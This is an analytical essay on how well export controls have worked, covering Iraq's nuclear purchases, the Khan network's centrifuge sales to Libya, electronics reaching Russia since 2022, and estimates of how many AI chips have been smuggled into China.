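Much of Iraq's general industrial buying was legal. Between 1985 and August 1990, the United States approved 771 export licences for dual-use goods worth $1.5 billion and rejected 362 applications worth $469 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), an approval rate of 68% by number and 76% by value. Few foreign policy controls applied to these goods before Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Exporters shipped only about $500 million of the approved goods, or about a third by value, The New York Times reported. Most of these goods may have had nothing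 to do with nuclear weapons.

Fear of exposure stopped at least one large purchase. In 1987 Iraqi officials asked two German companies, Degussa and Leybold, for a foundry, saying they wanted to process tungsten. The companies' representatives realized this was a cover story but offered to help, and the companies later bid about $120 million to supply the equipment. Iraq declined the bid because it suspected that such willing suppliers might be working for Western intelligence, and because German staff would have had to visit the secret weapons site.

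Inspectors uncovered the electromagnetic programme in 1991, about ten years after it began. West German officials had grown suspicious earlier, and a company cancelled a training course for Iraqi engineers planned for 1990. The inspectors had wide powers to search but still didn't find everything. Iraq began to reveal its procurement networks only after high-level talks in 1993, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. In August 1995 the former head of the weapons programme defected, and Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and enough of one material for over 1,000 centrifuges.

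Iraq's account also kept changing. In 1991 it said its unfinished factory could make 200 centrifuges a year, while inspectors thought 600 more likely and 2,000 possible. In 1996 it admitted it had planned to make 1,000 a year at first and 4,000 later.

Despite all these purchases, Iraq produced no more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. Estimates of how close it was to a bomb differ. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) judged that the electromagnetic factory put Iraq 18 to 30 months from enough material for a bomb. Albright, writing after the fuller disclosures, projected that Iraq would have had enough for a first bomb by 1995 and for 17 by 2000 if the programme had continued and succeeded. Iraq officially planned to have the 1,000 centrifuges running in 1994, but the head of the centrifuge programme told Albright that 1997 or 1998 was more realistic.

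Poor workmanship explains some of the gap between what Iraq bought and what it could build. Albright assumes that inspectors at the Iraqi factory would have rejected 50 to 75% of the centrifuges it made. To get 1,000 good machines, Iraq would therefore have had to make 2,000 to 4,000, and materials for 10,000 would have yielded 2,500 to 5,000 good ones. Iraq had imported several times its threshold quantity of some items, but it had not yet learned to turn them into reliable machines.

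### Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges

Khan's network later began selling as well as buying. Libya is the best-documented customer because it gave up its programme in December 2003 and opened it to inspectors.

Khan first offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). The official thought the technology demanded too much of Libya's science and industry, and Libya refused. Between 1989 and 1991 Libya bought information from the network but decided it was not worth the price. Libya returned to the network in 1995 and in 1997 received its first complete centrifuges, of a basic type called the L-1. In 2000 the network delivered two of a more advanced type, the L-2, and Libya ordered 5,000 more, later raising the order to 10,000.

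The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) adds details about the missing parts and the uranium gas that centrifuges process.

| Item | Ordered or agreed | Arrived by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | Not stated | 20 complete; parts for 200 more, without rotors or magnets |
| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000, besides the two samples | The two samples; many other parts, but none of the rotating ones |
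| Uranium gas | 20 tonnes | About 1.65 tonnes |
| Workshop for making centrifuge parts | One | One |

Libya therefore received 8% of the uranium gas and none of the 10,000 working centrifuges it had ordered, although someone counting crates would have thought that much of the order had arrived. The network may never have had the rotating parts to sell. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the network seemed to have trouble finding a workshop that could make them. The Malaysian company that made many of the simpler parts did not make the rotating parts.

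Libya also made little use of the equipment it had. It began to install three small cascades, designed for 9, 19 and 64 L-1 machines. The total of 92 was more than four times the number of complete machines it had received. None of the cascades was finished when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002. Inspectors later found the L-2 parts in unopened boxes. Libya had also ordered a uranium-processing plant from a Far Eastern country in 1984. The plant arrived without assembly or operating instructions and spent about 12 years in storage, and Libya never ran uranium through it.

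The network spread its manufacturing and shipping widely. The IAEA lists 13 countries where companies or individuals supplied parts and equipment for the L-2 order. The Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, according to OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*. The network then sent the parts on to Libya.

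### The seizure of the BBC China

In late September 2003, American and British intelligence services discovered that a German-owned freighter, the *BBC China*, was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. With help from the German government, the United States got the owner to divert the ship to southern Italy after it passed through the Suez Canal. Officials boarded it in early October. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reported that the ship was then less than two days from Libya and that its manifest did not list the parts, which were worth tens of millions of dollars.

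Italian authorities seized five containers, according to The Washington Times (2004). They missed at least one more, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya, which had renounced its weapons programme three months earlier, reported it to the IAEA. If there were six containers, the authorities stopped 83% of a shipment they knew about, on a ship they had in port. This figure doesn't cover any earlier shipments they missed, and L-2 parts had been arriving in large quantities since December 2002.

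The interception led investigators to another part of the order. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, police in South Africa found a system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges, which the network had intended for Libya. The IAEA reported that Libyan engineers had visited another African country to study equipment for all 10,000 centrifuges. If both accounts describe the same equipment, their figures for its capacity differ tenfold.

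Some of the parts Libya ordered were never found. In June 2004 a US State Department official gave the Arms Control Association three possible explanations: the suppliers had cheated Libya, someone had sent the parts back, or a third party had them. The last possibility matters because undelivered goods may have gone to a different buyer instead of being intercepted.

American officials disagreed about whether the seizure made Libya give up its nuclear weapons program. One told Dawn that it seemed to have sped up negotiations already under way with the United States and Britain. Another thought a causal link was arguable but would be hard to prove. The intelligence behind the seizure probably mattered more than the loss of five containers, since it showed Libya's leaders that their supplier was no longer secret. By the time of the seizure, almost 20 years had passed since Khan's first offer,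 and six since the first complete centrifuges arrived.

### Why Iran and North Korea got further

Khan sold the basic centrifuge design to Iran as well, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. Iran began dealing with the network in 1987 and received parts for about 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. An exile group exposed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, about 15 years after the first deal. By 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and had built nearly all of them itself.

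North Korea seems to have needed even fewer imported machines. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in 2006 that Khan had sent the country nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2010 North Korean officials showed visiting American scientists a plant they said held 2,000.

| Buyer | Centrifuges from the network | Centrifuges the buyer later had |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | 22 complete, plus many incomplete sets of parts | No finished cascade |
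| Iran | Parts for about 500 | About 19,000 installed by 2015 |
| North Korea | Nearly two dozen, by Musharraf's account | 2,000 in 2010, by its own account |

The outcome depended on what the buyers could do with the imported machines, as it had in the Soviet bloc. The number of machines imported doesn't predict it. The IAEA found that Libya had obtained nearly all of its nuclear technology from abroad, so its dependence share was close to 100%, and the programme could not survive the loss of its suppliers. Even if Iran used all 500 sets of parts, smuggled machines made up less than 3% of its total in 2015.

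Once a country can make its own centrifuges, controls on finished machines have little effect. Governments can still control the materials, instruments and machine tools used to make them. Iran continued to buy some of these abroad, and photographs of its centrifuge plant show pressure gauges from an American manufacturer. But a country can stockpile materials, and it needs fewer shipments of tools than of machines. Its factory can also replace machines destroyed by sabotage or accidents.

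Iran's progress was still slow. It announced its first enriched uranium in 2006, 19 years after its first deal with the network, although part of the delay came from a suspension it had agreed with European governments. Supporters of export controls would expect slow progress, but bad management or a lack of urgency could also explain it.

The UN Security Council set up expert panels to monitor sanctions on North Korea in 2009 and on Iran in 2010. The panels examined seized goods and reported that both countries bought through front companies and that North Korea also used diplomats. In 2014 the panel on Iran reported that detected attempts to buy forbidden goods had fallen since mid-2013. It thought that diplomacy might be improving or that Iran might have become better at hiding its purchases. Greater domestic production would also reduce detected attempts. A fall in detected cases is therefore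 weak evidence that sanctions are working. The panel on North Korea closed in 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal.

### Whether controls can stop a determined state

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge, of a kind developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or controlled materials. Weapons technology has not advanced while ordinary industry has, so work that once required the best tools available no longer does. Kemp thinks this technical barrier disappeared gradually during the 1970s and 1980s.

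The evidence comes mostly from the history of centrifuge programmes in 20 countries. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that 13 of the 20 built enrichment plants without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts 14 that succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp also cites an early American trial in which a team of no more than 15 people succeeded within 15 months, according to the National Security Archive.

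The American trial shows that the task does not need a huge organisation. But the team had a design that already worked and access to American industry. Iraq, with German experts and many imported parts, needed about two years to get its first centrifuge of this type running. Libya began in the early 1980s, also with a foreign expert, and first successfully tested a single centrifuge in 2000.

The list of 20 countries also includes industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, which never built a bomb. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* draws the opposite conclusion from Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, which could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases. Both conclusions can be right, because most countries that have built centrifuges may have managed alone, while most of those that wanted a bomb badly enough to defy the rest of the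 world needed help. Controls are aimed mainly at the second group, so a success rate for all 20 understates the value of controls.

Kemp would reply that countries that needed help in the past may not need it now. Pakistan started buying in the 1970s, when, by Kemp's own account, the technical barrier still existed. Countries may also import parts because it is quicker, not because they have to. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that a state still has to know how to run a research programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, fell short because of their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions, and controls can make such weaknesses worse. Jenkins notes that Kemp accepts that controls make the task harder. The remaining disagreement is over how much delay controls cause and whether that delay is worth the effort.

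FAS's undated article *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* defends controls on the grounds that the necessary materials, parts and machine tools are still unusual enough for governments to monitor the trade in them. Controls can therefore be useful even when they stop nothing, because a country that buys abroad has to deal with suppliers, banks and shipping companies, any of which can expose it, as in the case of the *BBC China*. A country that makes everything at home avoids these risks, and Kemp warns that a secret centrifuge programme is very hard to detect. Controls that push a determined country into home production may also deprive foreign governments of their best source of information about its programme.

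It is hard to measure how long controls delayed nuclear programmes, because nobody knows how fast the programmes would have moved without them. Iraq offers the clearest evidence of delay. Controls kept it from getting all its prototype parts and critical laser equipment, and the embargo held up its factory. But the embargo was a response to an invasion, and the war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Controls probably helped make the rotating parts hard for Libya to obtain, while its own weaknesses kept it from using much of what it did receive.

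Delay is valuable only if something else stops the program before the country can build a bomb. War stopped Iraq's program, and a political settlement stopped Libya's. Nothing stopped Pakistan's, and it built a bomb despite whatever delay the controls caused. Kemp therefore recommends that governments do more to address the reasons countries want nuclear weapons, such as security threats and the search for status. Albright, by contrast, stresses that supplier countries repeatedly underestimated their opponents and closed loopholes only after major scandals. On that view, the historical record shows what weak controls achieved, and stricter ones might do better.

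### The networks nobody caught

Historians know about these networks because Iraq lost a war, Libya confessed, and intelligence work and an intercepted ship exposed Khan's later sales. A network that stayed hidden would not appear in the record, so the known cases are a biased sample.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose five of ten networks are clumsy, each with a 20% chance of supplying a full programme and an 80% chance of exposure. The other five are careful, each with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of exposure. If exposure doesn't depend on success within each group, about five networks become known, four clumsy and one careful. The known networks have an average success rate of 32%, compared with 50% for all ten.

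Some of the missing cases would point the other way. A country that quietly gives up after suppliers refuse to sell leaves little trace, whereas a nuclear test makes a success public. Libya's refusal of Khan's first offer came to light two decades later, and only because Libya cooperated. Other governments may have decided just as early that the task was too hard, and controls may have been one reason.

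The IAEA could not confirm everything Libya disclosed. It distinguishes statements that are "consistent" with its findings from those that are merely "not inconsistent", meaning it has too little information to confirm them but no credible evidence against them. It judged Libya's account of the L-2 purchases "consistent" because it could check payment and shipping records, but its account of the 1980s only "not inconsistent". The IAEA also found that much of the network's information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form. Inspectors can count centrifuges and ship them out of a country, as they did in Libya, but they cannot establish how many copies of a computer file exist or who has them.

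## Electronics reaching Russia since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and several partners restricted exports to Russia. According to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), the bans covered goods that had made up 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The trade data are better than for any earlier embargo because researchers obtained Russian customs records of individual transactions up to 2023, which show who made each item, who sold it and where it was shipped from.

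### Ordinary chips in missiles

The coalition keeps a common list of 50 types of high-priority goods, often called battlefield goods, that Russia needs for its weapons. The top tier contains integrated circuits (microchips) that Russia needs for precision-guided weapons and does not make itself. Lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

Most of the chips are ordinary. The world buys nearly 1 trillion chips a year, and AI processors are a small percentage of them (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The rest are mainly inexpensive parts, such as microcontrollers, that also go into cars, consumer electronics and medical devices.

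By January 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had identified 2,797 foreign parts in Russian weapons, 72% of them from American companies and only 4% from Chinese ones. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a sign that Russia has not found substitutes. However, Russia may have bought some of the parts before the war, and the count leaves out Russian-made parts, so the 72% figure does not measure how much Russia depends on American parts.

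No single company accounts for much of the trade. Intel, the largest producer of the battlefield goods that Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023, made 4% of them by value. The largest seller, a Hong Kong firm, sold less than 2%. The trade is also easy to hide among legitimate sales. Russia imported about $2.1 billion of semiconductors on the list in those ten months, while China imported $349 billion of semiconductors of all kinds that year.

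### The fall and the recovery

Bilousova and colleagues wrote their report for the KSE Institute, a think tank at the Kyiv School of Economics, and the Yermak-McFaul group, which advises governments on sanctions. They tracked battlefield goods and a broader set of "critical components" that includes car parts.

| Period | Battlefield goods, monthly average | Change from before the controls | Critical components, monthly average | Change from before the controls |
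|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021–February 2022 | $1.04bn | – | $3.21bn | – |
| March–July 2022 | $0.57bn | −46% | $1.69bn | −47% |
| August–December 2022 | $1.04bn | 0% | $2.41bn | −25% |
| January–October 2023 | $0.93bn | −10% | $2.29bn | −29% |

Imports of battlefield goods halved for five months and then recovered almost completely. The 10% fall is approximate, since the report's ten-month total for 2023 of $8.77 billion averages $877 million a month, a fall of about 16%.

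How far imports fell also depends on the pre-war baseline. Russia stocked up before the invasion, importing $1.59 billion of battlefield goods a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without that quarter, the pre-war average falls to about $0.89 billion a month, and imports in 2023 were back to roughly that level.

More recent figures are less reliable because the available Russian customs records are incomplete after 2023. Risinger and Hilgenstock instead use other countries' reported exports to Russia. In their July 2026 edition, they find that imports of battlefield goods fell by more than half "for an extended period" and have not returned to their pre-war level. Their data don't include the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023. They also acknowledge in their April edition that the method systematically undercounts, with China and Hong Kong as two important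 sources of the discrepancy. The customs records are the better source for 2023, and nobody has an equally good figure for 2025.

Sanctioned goods in general recovered less than battlefield goods. Egorov and colleagues compared sanctioned goods with goods that no country had banned and found that imports of banned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55%, but imports of banned products from all countries together fell by only 27% through 2023. Other suppliers and routes therefore made up about half of the loss.

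Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, reach a similar total by tracking trademarks. For industrial and dual-use goods, middlemen in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in Western brands, and brands from neutral countries replaced another 23 to 40%. Egorov and colleagues, by contrast, attribute nearly all of the increase in imports from friendly countries to rerouting and very little to goods made there. The difference may come partly from classification, because a Western-brand chip made in China counts as Chinese by origin and Western by trademark.

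### Through Hong Kong, Turkey and Central Asia

Direct trade nearly stopped, with EU exports of high-priority and economically critical goods to Russia at 2% of their pre-war value in November 2023, according to EconPol (2024). But data from Bilousova and colleagues for January to October 2023 show that the coalition's share of the trade depends on which stage of the supply chain is measured.

| Stage of the supply chain | Coalition countries' share of Russia's battlefield imports |
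|---|---|
| Headquarters of the producer | 43.9% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% |
| Location of the final seller | 9.7% |
| Country of final shipment | 4.8% |

Customs officers in coalition countries could therefore have inspected less than 5% of these goods on their final journey to Russia. Many Western-brand goods never enter a coalition country because they are made in China or elsewhere in Asia. China shipped 53% of the total, Hong Kong 23%, and Turkey and the United Arab Emirates about 5% each. Some of the trade was legal under exemptions, so these shares are not smuggling rates.

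Central Asia and the Caucasus attracted much attention because European exports there rose so quickly. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), another version of *The Eurasian Roundabout*, found that traders set up new routes through Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic within two to four months. For some goods, most shipments apparently went missing on the way through Russia. In one category of engine parts, the imports recorded by Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic fell from 95% of Europe's reported exports to them in 2021 to 17% in 2022.

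Yet the extra exports to all three countries equalled less than 10% of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. In the first year of the First World War, by contrast, the rise in New York's exports to Scandinavia nearly matched the fall in its exports to Germany. The share for Russia varied widely between products. For more than 450 types of goods, the extra exports replaced over half of the lost trade, and for laptops they replaced all of it.

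Risinger and Hilgenstock likewise find little evidence of large-scale diversion of battlefield goods through Russia's customs-union partners, apart from network equipment. They can't rule it out for Hong Kong, Turkey or the Emirates, whose normal imports are so large that extra goods for Russia would not stand out. The Central Asian route is still open. A report described by bne IntelliNews found that some high-priority exports from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia grew in 2025.

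Russia found top-tier chips much harder to replace than bearings and optical parts. In 2021 the Netherlands sold Russia about $20 million of these chips a month. Hong Kong is now the largest supplier, but its reported sales barely match what the Netherlands alone used to sell. Russia bought bearings and optical parts from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. It now imports more computer-controlled machine tools than before the war, mostly from China.

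### The mark-up as a tax

Higher prices explain part of the recovery, because all these figures are in dollars. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised the price of export-controlled goods by 87% for Russian buyers and by 9% for others, according to Bank of Finland research reported in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). The price Russians paid relative to other buyers therefore rose by about 72% (1.87 ÷ 1.09). Other estimates vary with the goods and the comparison used.

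| Goods | Price increase or mark-up | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned goods from Turkey | 25–55% | Turkey's other exports | Fortune, from the Bank of Finland |
| Western brands under sanctions | about 25% on average | price trends for neutral brands of the same product | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| High-priority goods from all suppliers | below 50% for most of the war | world prices | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
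| Machine tools from China | about 300% in 2025 | prices China's other customers pay | Risinger and Hilgenstock |

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) estimates a larger increase of 122% for the high-priority list. Emlinger and Lefebvre rule out a switch to more expensive countries as the cause, since Russia's new suppliers had generally been cheaper than its old ones. Freight and insurance explain only about 3 points of a 13% rise in import prices overall. By elimination, they conclude that sellers mainly raised their profit margins.

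For Russia, a mark-up works like a tax on imports, except that foreign sellers keep the revenue. Suppose Russia used to buy 100 parts for $100 and now faces a 50% mark-up. It can spend $150 on the same 100 parts or buy 67 parts with its old budget. Russia's battlefield imports ran at about $10.5 billion a year in 2023. If a 50% mark-up applied to all of them, about $3.5 billion of that was mark-up.

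The same reasoning converts value into volume:

volume leakage = import value as a share of the old value ÷ (1 + price increase)

With import value at 90% of its old level, a 50% price increase implies volume leakage of 60%, and a 122% increase implies about 41%. This range is rough because a customs category can include both cheap and expensive models, so the average price also rises when Russia buys more of the expensive ones.

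Emlinger and Lefebvre argue that the sanctions hurt Russia through higher prices rather than lost imports. They find that other suppliers fully made up for lost imports in 73% of high-priority categories, although this figure counts minor and major categories equally. Risinger and Hilgenstock, however, find that import quantities fell steeply.

Evidence from Russian companies suggests that shortages mattered too. Egorov and colleagues found that firms that had relied on imports later banned lost 14% of their revenue relative to similar firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. Competitors did not make up for the lost output.

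The harm to the war effort was less visible. The Ukrainian government estimated that Russia made about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and 115 by the end of 2023. Doubling the price of a cheap chip adds little to the cost of a missile, and the army can probably outbid civilian buyers for scarce parts. Raising the price of parts is a poor way to stop a government from making something it values far more than the parts.

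### Pressure on foreign banks

The coalition could not order Chinese or Turkish companies to stop selling, but the United States could threaten their banks with secondary sanctions, which are penalties on outsiders who deal with the target. In December 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14114 authorised these sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. A former US Treasury lawyer quoted in GTR's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks* said banks had to choose between access to the dollar system and business with sanctioned Russian companies. Banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia reportedly began to delay or refuse Russian payments, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

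In 2023, India sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of a category of goods that includes electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. Sales reached $137 million in August 2024, second only to China's, then fell to $7 million in September. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July, and Risinger and Hilgenstock attribute the drop mainly to that warning. The timing fits, but a few unusually large orders could also explain such a short spike.

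Other evidence also suggests that banks matter. In *Lost in transit*, Chupilkin and colleagues found less rerouting through Russia's neighbours in goods that traders usually buy with letters of credit, which require banks at both ends to check the customer. This pattern appeared in data for 2022 and 2023, before the American order.

China still supplies about three-quarters of Russia's reported high-priority imports despite the threat of secondary sanctions. If payments had suddenly become much harder, one would expect the premium Chinese suppliers charge to have risen immediately after the order, but it did not. Secondary sanctions seem to work best on countries whose trade with Russia is small compared with what their banks could lose.

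### How AI servers differ from cheap microchips

AI chips should be easier to control than microcontrollers. Five companies design most AI chips, so governments can ask those few firms to check their customers. The chips are also expensive. In one alleged smuggling plot that Gerut describes, a buyer ordered 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. AI chips usually travel inside servers, and a server with eight of them usually weighs more than 100 kilograms, while thousands of microcontrollers can fit in a suitcase.

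Unlike microcontrollers in missiles, large AI systems also need maintenance. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

High prices also help smugglers. A 50% mark-up brings in $2.50 on a $5 chip but over $113,000 on a $227,000 server, and the larger sum is enough to pay for false papers and several middlemen. A manufacturer's size does not guarantee that it can control where its products go. Dell and Supermicro, both major server makers, were among the 15 largest producers of Russia's battlefield imports in 2023, together accounting for about $190 million in ten months.

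In November 2026 WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that openly advertised restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers. One of them, Runli Tech, offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips on its Russian-language Telegram channel on 12 October. It said the servers were in Malaysia and would go to Hong Kong and then to Russia or another country. At eight chips per server, that would be 640 chips. Even at a 2023 price of $227,000 per server, the offer would be worth about $18 million, nearly as much as Russia used to spend in a month on top-tier chips from the Netherlands.

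An advertisement doesn't prove that the seller has the goods or that anyone bought them, but trade records show that Runli Tech has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies in the past three years. The company declined to comment to WireScreen. On 16 November the United States introduced a licence requirement for chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. Three days later, Runli Tech warned its Russian customers that having stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed that it could legally re-export the chips.

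## How many AI chips have been smuggled to China

Researchers have much less evidence on AI chips smuggled to China than on Russia's electronics, which they could trace through customs records and parts that Ukrainian soldiers took from Russian weapons. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) points out that nobody in China has a similar reason to collect smuggled hardware and expose it. Most estimates therefore extrapolate from court cases, press investigations and sellers' advertisements.

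The incentive to smuggle has changed with the rules. The first US controls, in October 2022, covered Nvidia's A100 and more powerful chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A second rule stopped their sale in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the computing power of the H200, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. From April 2025 the H20 needed a licence too. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), new licensing in January 2026 reopened a way to sell the H200 to China. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*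 that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

Until late 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as the best on the market, so the estimates of large-scale smuggling start in 2024.

### The published estimates

Writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, more than ten times the median of their 2023 forecast. They considered two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from server makers or chip makers, and send on part of what they buy.

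Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much each one orders, so Grunewald and Fist gave each unknown a range. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the total. The totals ranged from about 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, which indicates how uncertain the estimate is. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also use Monte Carlo simulation.

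As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several can advertise the same ones. The listings also leave out chips that buyers have already installed.

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the estimate to 2025 with a simulation that gave 312,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for the added year. Adding the CNAS figure brought the total to 452,000, with a 90% range of 193,500 to 1.345 million.

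When ChinaTalk added the estimates for the two years, it counted each chip smuggled in 2024 as an H100, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to about 103,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. ChinaTalk's range is also probably too wide, because it came from adding the two low ends and the two high ends, and the true total would reach either extreme only if both years did.

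One newly public case can change such an estimate substantially. Including the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study gives a higher total through 2025 than ChinaTalk's, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, has the newest estimate: smuggled chips provide about 22% of Chinese AI companies' computing capacity, and chips rented abroad provide about 24%. 정 (2026), in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, reports these figures from The Wall Street Journal's account of the Institute's October study. The Institute puts total capacity at 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If the 22% applies to that total, smuggled chips account for about 1 million H100-equivalents.

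| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 17,000–770,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Institute for Progress | through 2026 | about 1 million H100-equivalents | – |

The estimates are broadly compatible, but they share inputs, which makes their agreement less reassuring. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese resellers largely from CNAS. Fist also held a position at the Institute for Progress when the CNAS paper came out. An error in the CNAS paper could therefore have passed into the later estimates.

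### Counting chips as they leave

Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips smuggled to China in two ways. The first starts with diversion, the point where chips leave legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI listed every public allegation of diversion from 2024 and 2025 and converted the chips in each to H100-equivalents.

| Case | Alleged or missing, H100-equivalents | Share of tally |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 141,000 | 50% |
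| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 39% |
| Ten smaller cases | about 30,000 | 11% |
| Total | 282,000 | 100% |

Some allegations are probably wrong or exaggerated, and some smuggling never comes to light. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and that about 24.5% of diversion has been detected. The simplest calculation is therefore:

total = alleged amount × accuracy ÷ detection rate

282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 921,000

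Yet Epoch AI's median from this method is only about 530,000, because it discounts individual cases before adding them up. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion of servers went to China. For Megaspeed, where an audit found 50,000 chips missing, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of them did.

The midpoints of the ranges are about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro and 56,000 for Megaspeed. Using these midpoints and counting the smaller cases at full value lowers the tally from 282,000 to 192,000, and the formula then gives about 627,000. Using the midpoints therefore accounts for three-quarters of the difference between 921,000 and 530,000. The rest probably comes from counting the smaller cases at less than full value and from how the simulation combines the ranges.

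The detection rate matters most, and Epoch AI has little direct evidence for it. With the discounted tally of 192,000, the formula gives:

| Detection rate | Estimated total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,536,000 |
| 24.5% | 627,000 |
| 60% | 256,000 |
| 80% | 192,000 |

The model's upper limit for detection is probably the 60% in the study's footnote rather than the 80% in its main text. Epoch AI describes its range for the number of resellers as lognormal, a skewed distribution whose median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends. If the detection range is also lognormal, 10% to 60% gives a median of 24.5%, the figure in the footnote, while 10% to 80% would give 28%.

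Megaspeed is the weakest large entry in the tally. Without it, the alleged amount falls from 282,000 to 171,000, and the simplest calculation gives 558,000 instead of 921,000. Epoch AI's own result would fall less, because it already counts only part of the missing chips. The discounted total would drop by 29%, from 627,000 to about 444,000. The entry could realistically turn out to be wrong, because Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, Grunewald reports, although it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

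The total may be larger. Grunewald also cites a report by The Information that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, in deals worth at least $7.5 billion. The report relies on two people who know the Megaspeed executive who allegedly helped arrange the shipments, and some of the chips may be ones that Megaspeed bought. Epoch AI's tally includes only about 157,000 chips in total, so even if it already covers some of the 240,000, many chips would still be missing from it.

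Those chips should raise the estimate of the total only to the extent that they show 24.5% was too high a figure for the old detection rate. Adding them to the tally and dividing by 24.5% again would be a mistake, because finding them also raised the detection rate. Suppose smugglers diverted 100 chips and investigators knew of 25. If investigators then discover another 25, the detection rate rises to 50% and the total is still 100, but dividing by the old rate of 25% would give 200.

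Applying one detection rate to every case is also questionable, because a scheme that moves billions of dollars of servers over many months leaves more invoices and involves more people than a student with six chips in a suitcase. If investigators had found, for example, 60% of large-scale smuggling but only 10% of small-scale smuggling, the two large cases would imply a total of about 216,000 H100-equivalents and the ten small ones about 240,000, or 456,000 together. However, the report of 240,000 chips suggests that very large flows can also stay hidden for years, which is a reason to doubt that large-scale smuggling is so much easier to detect.

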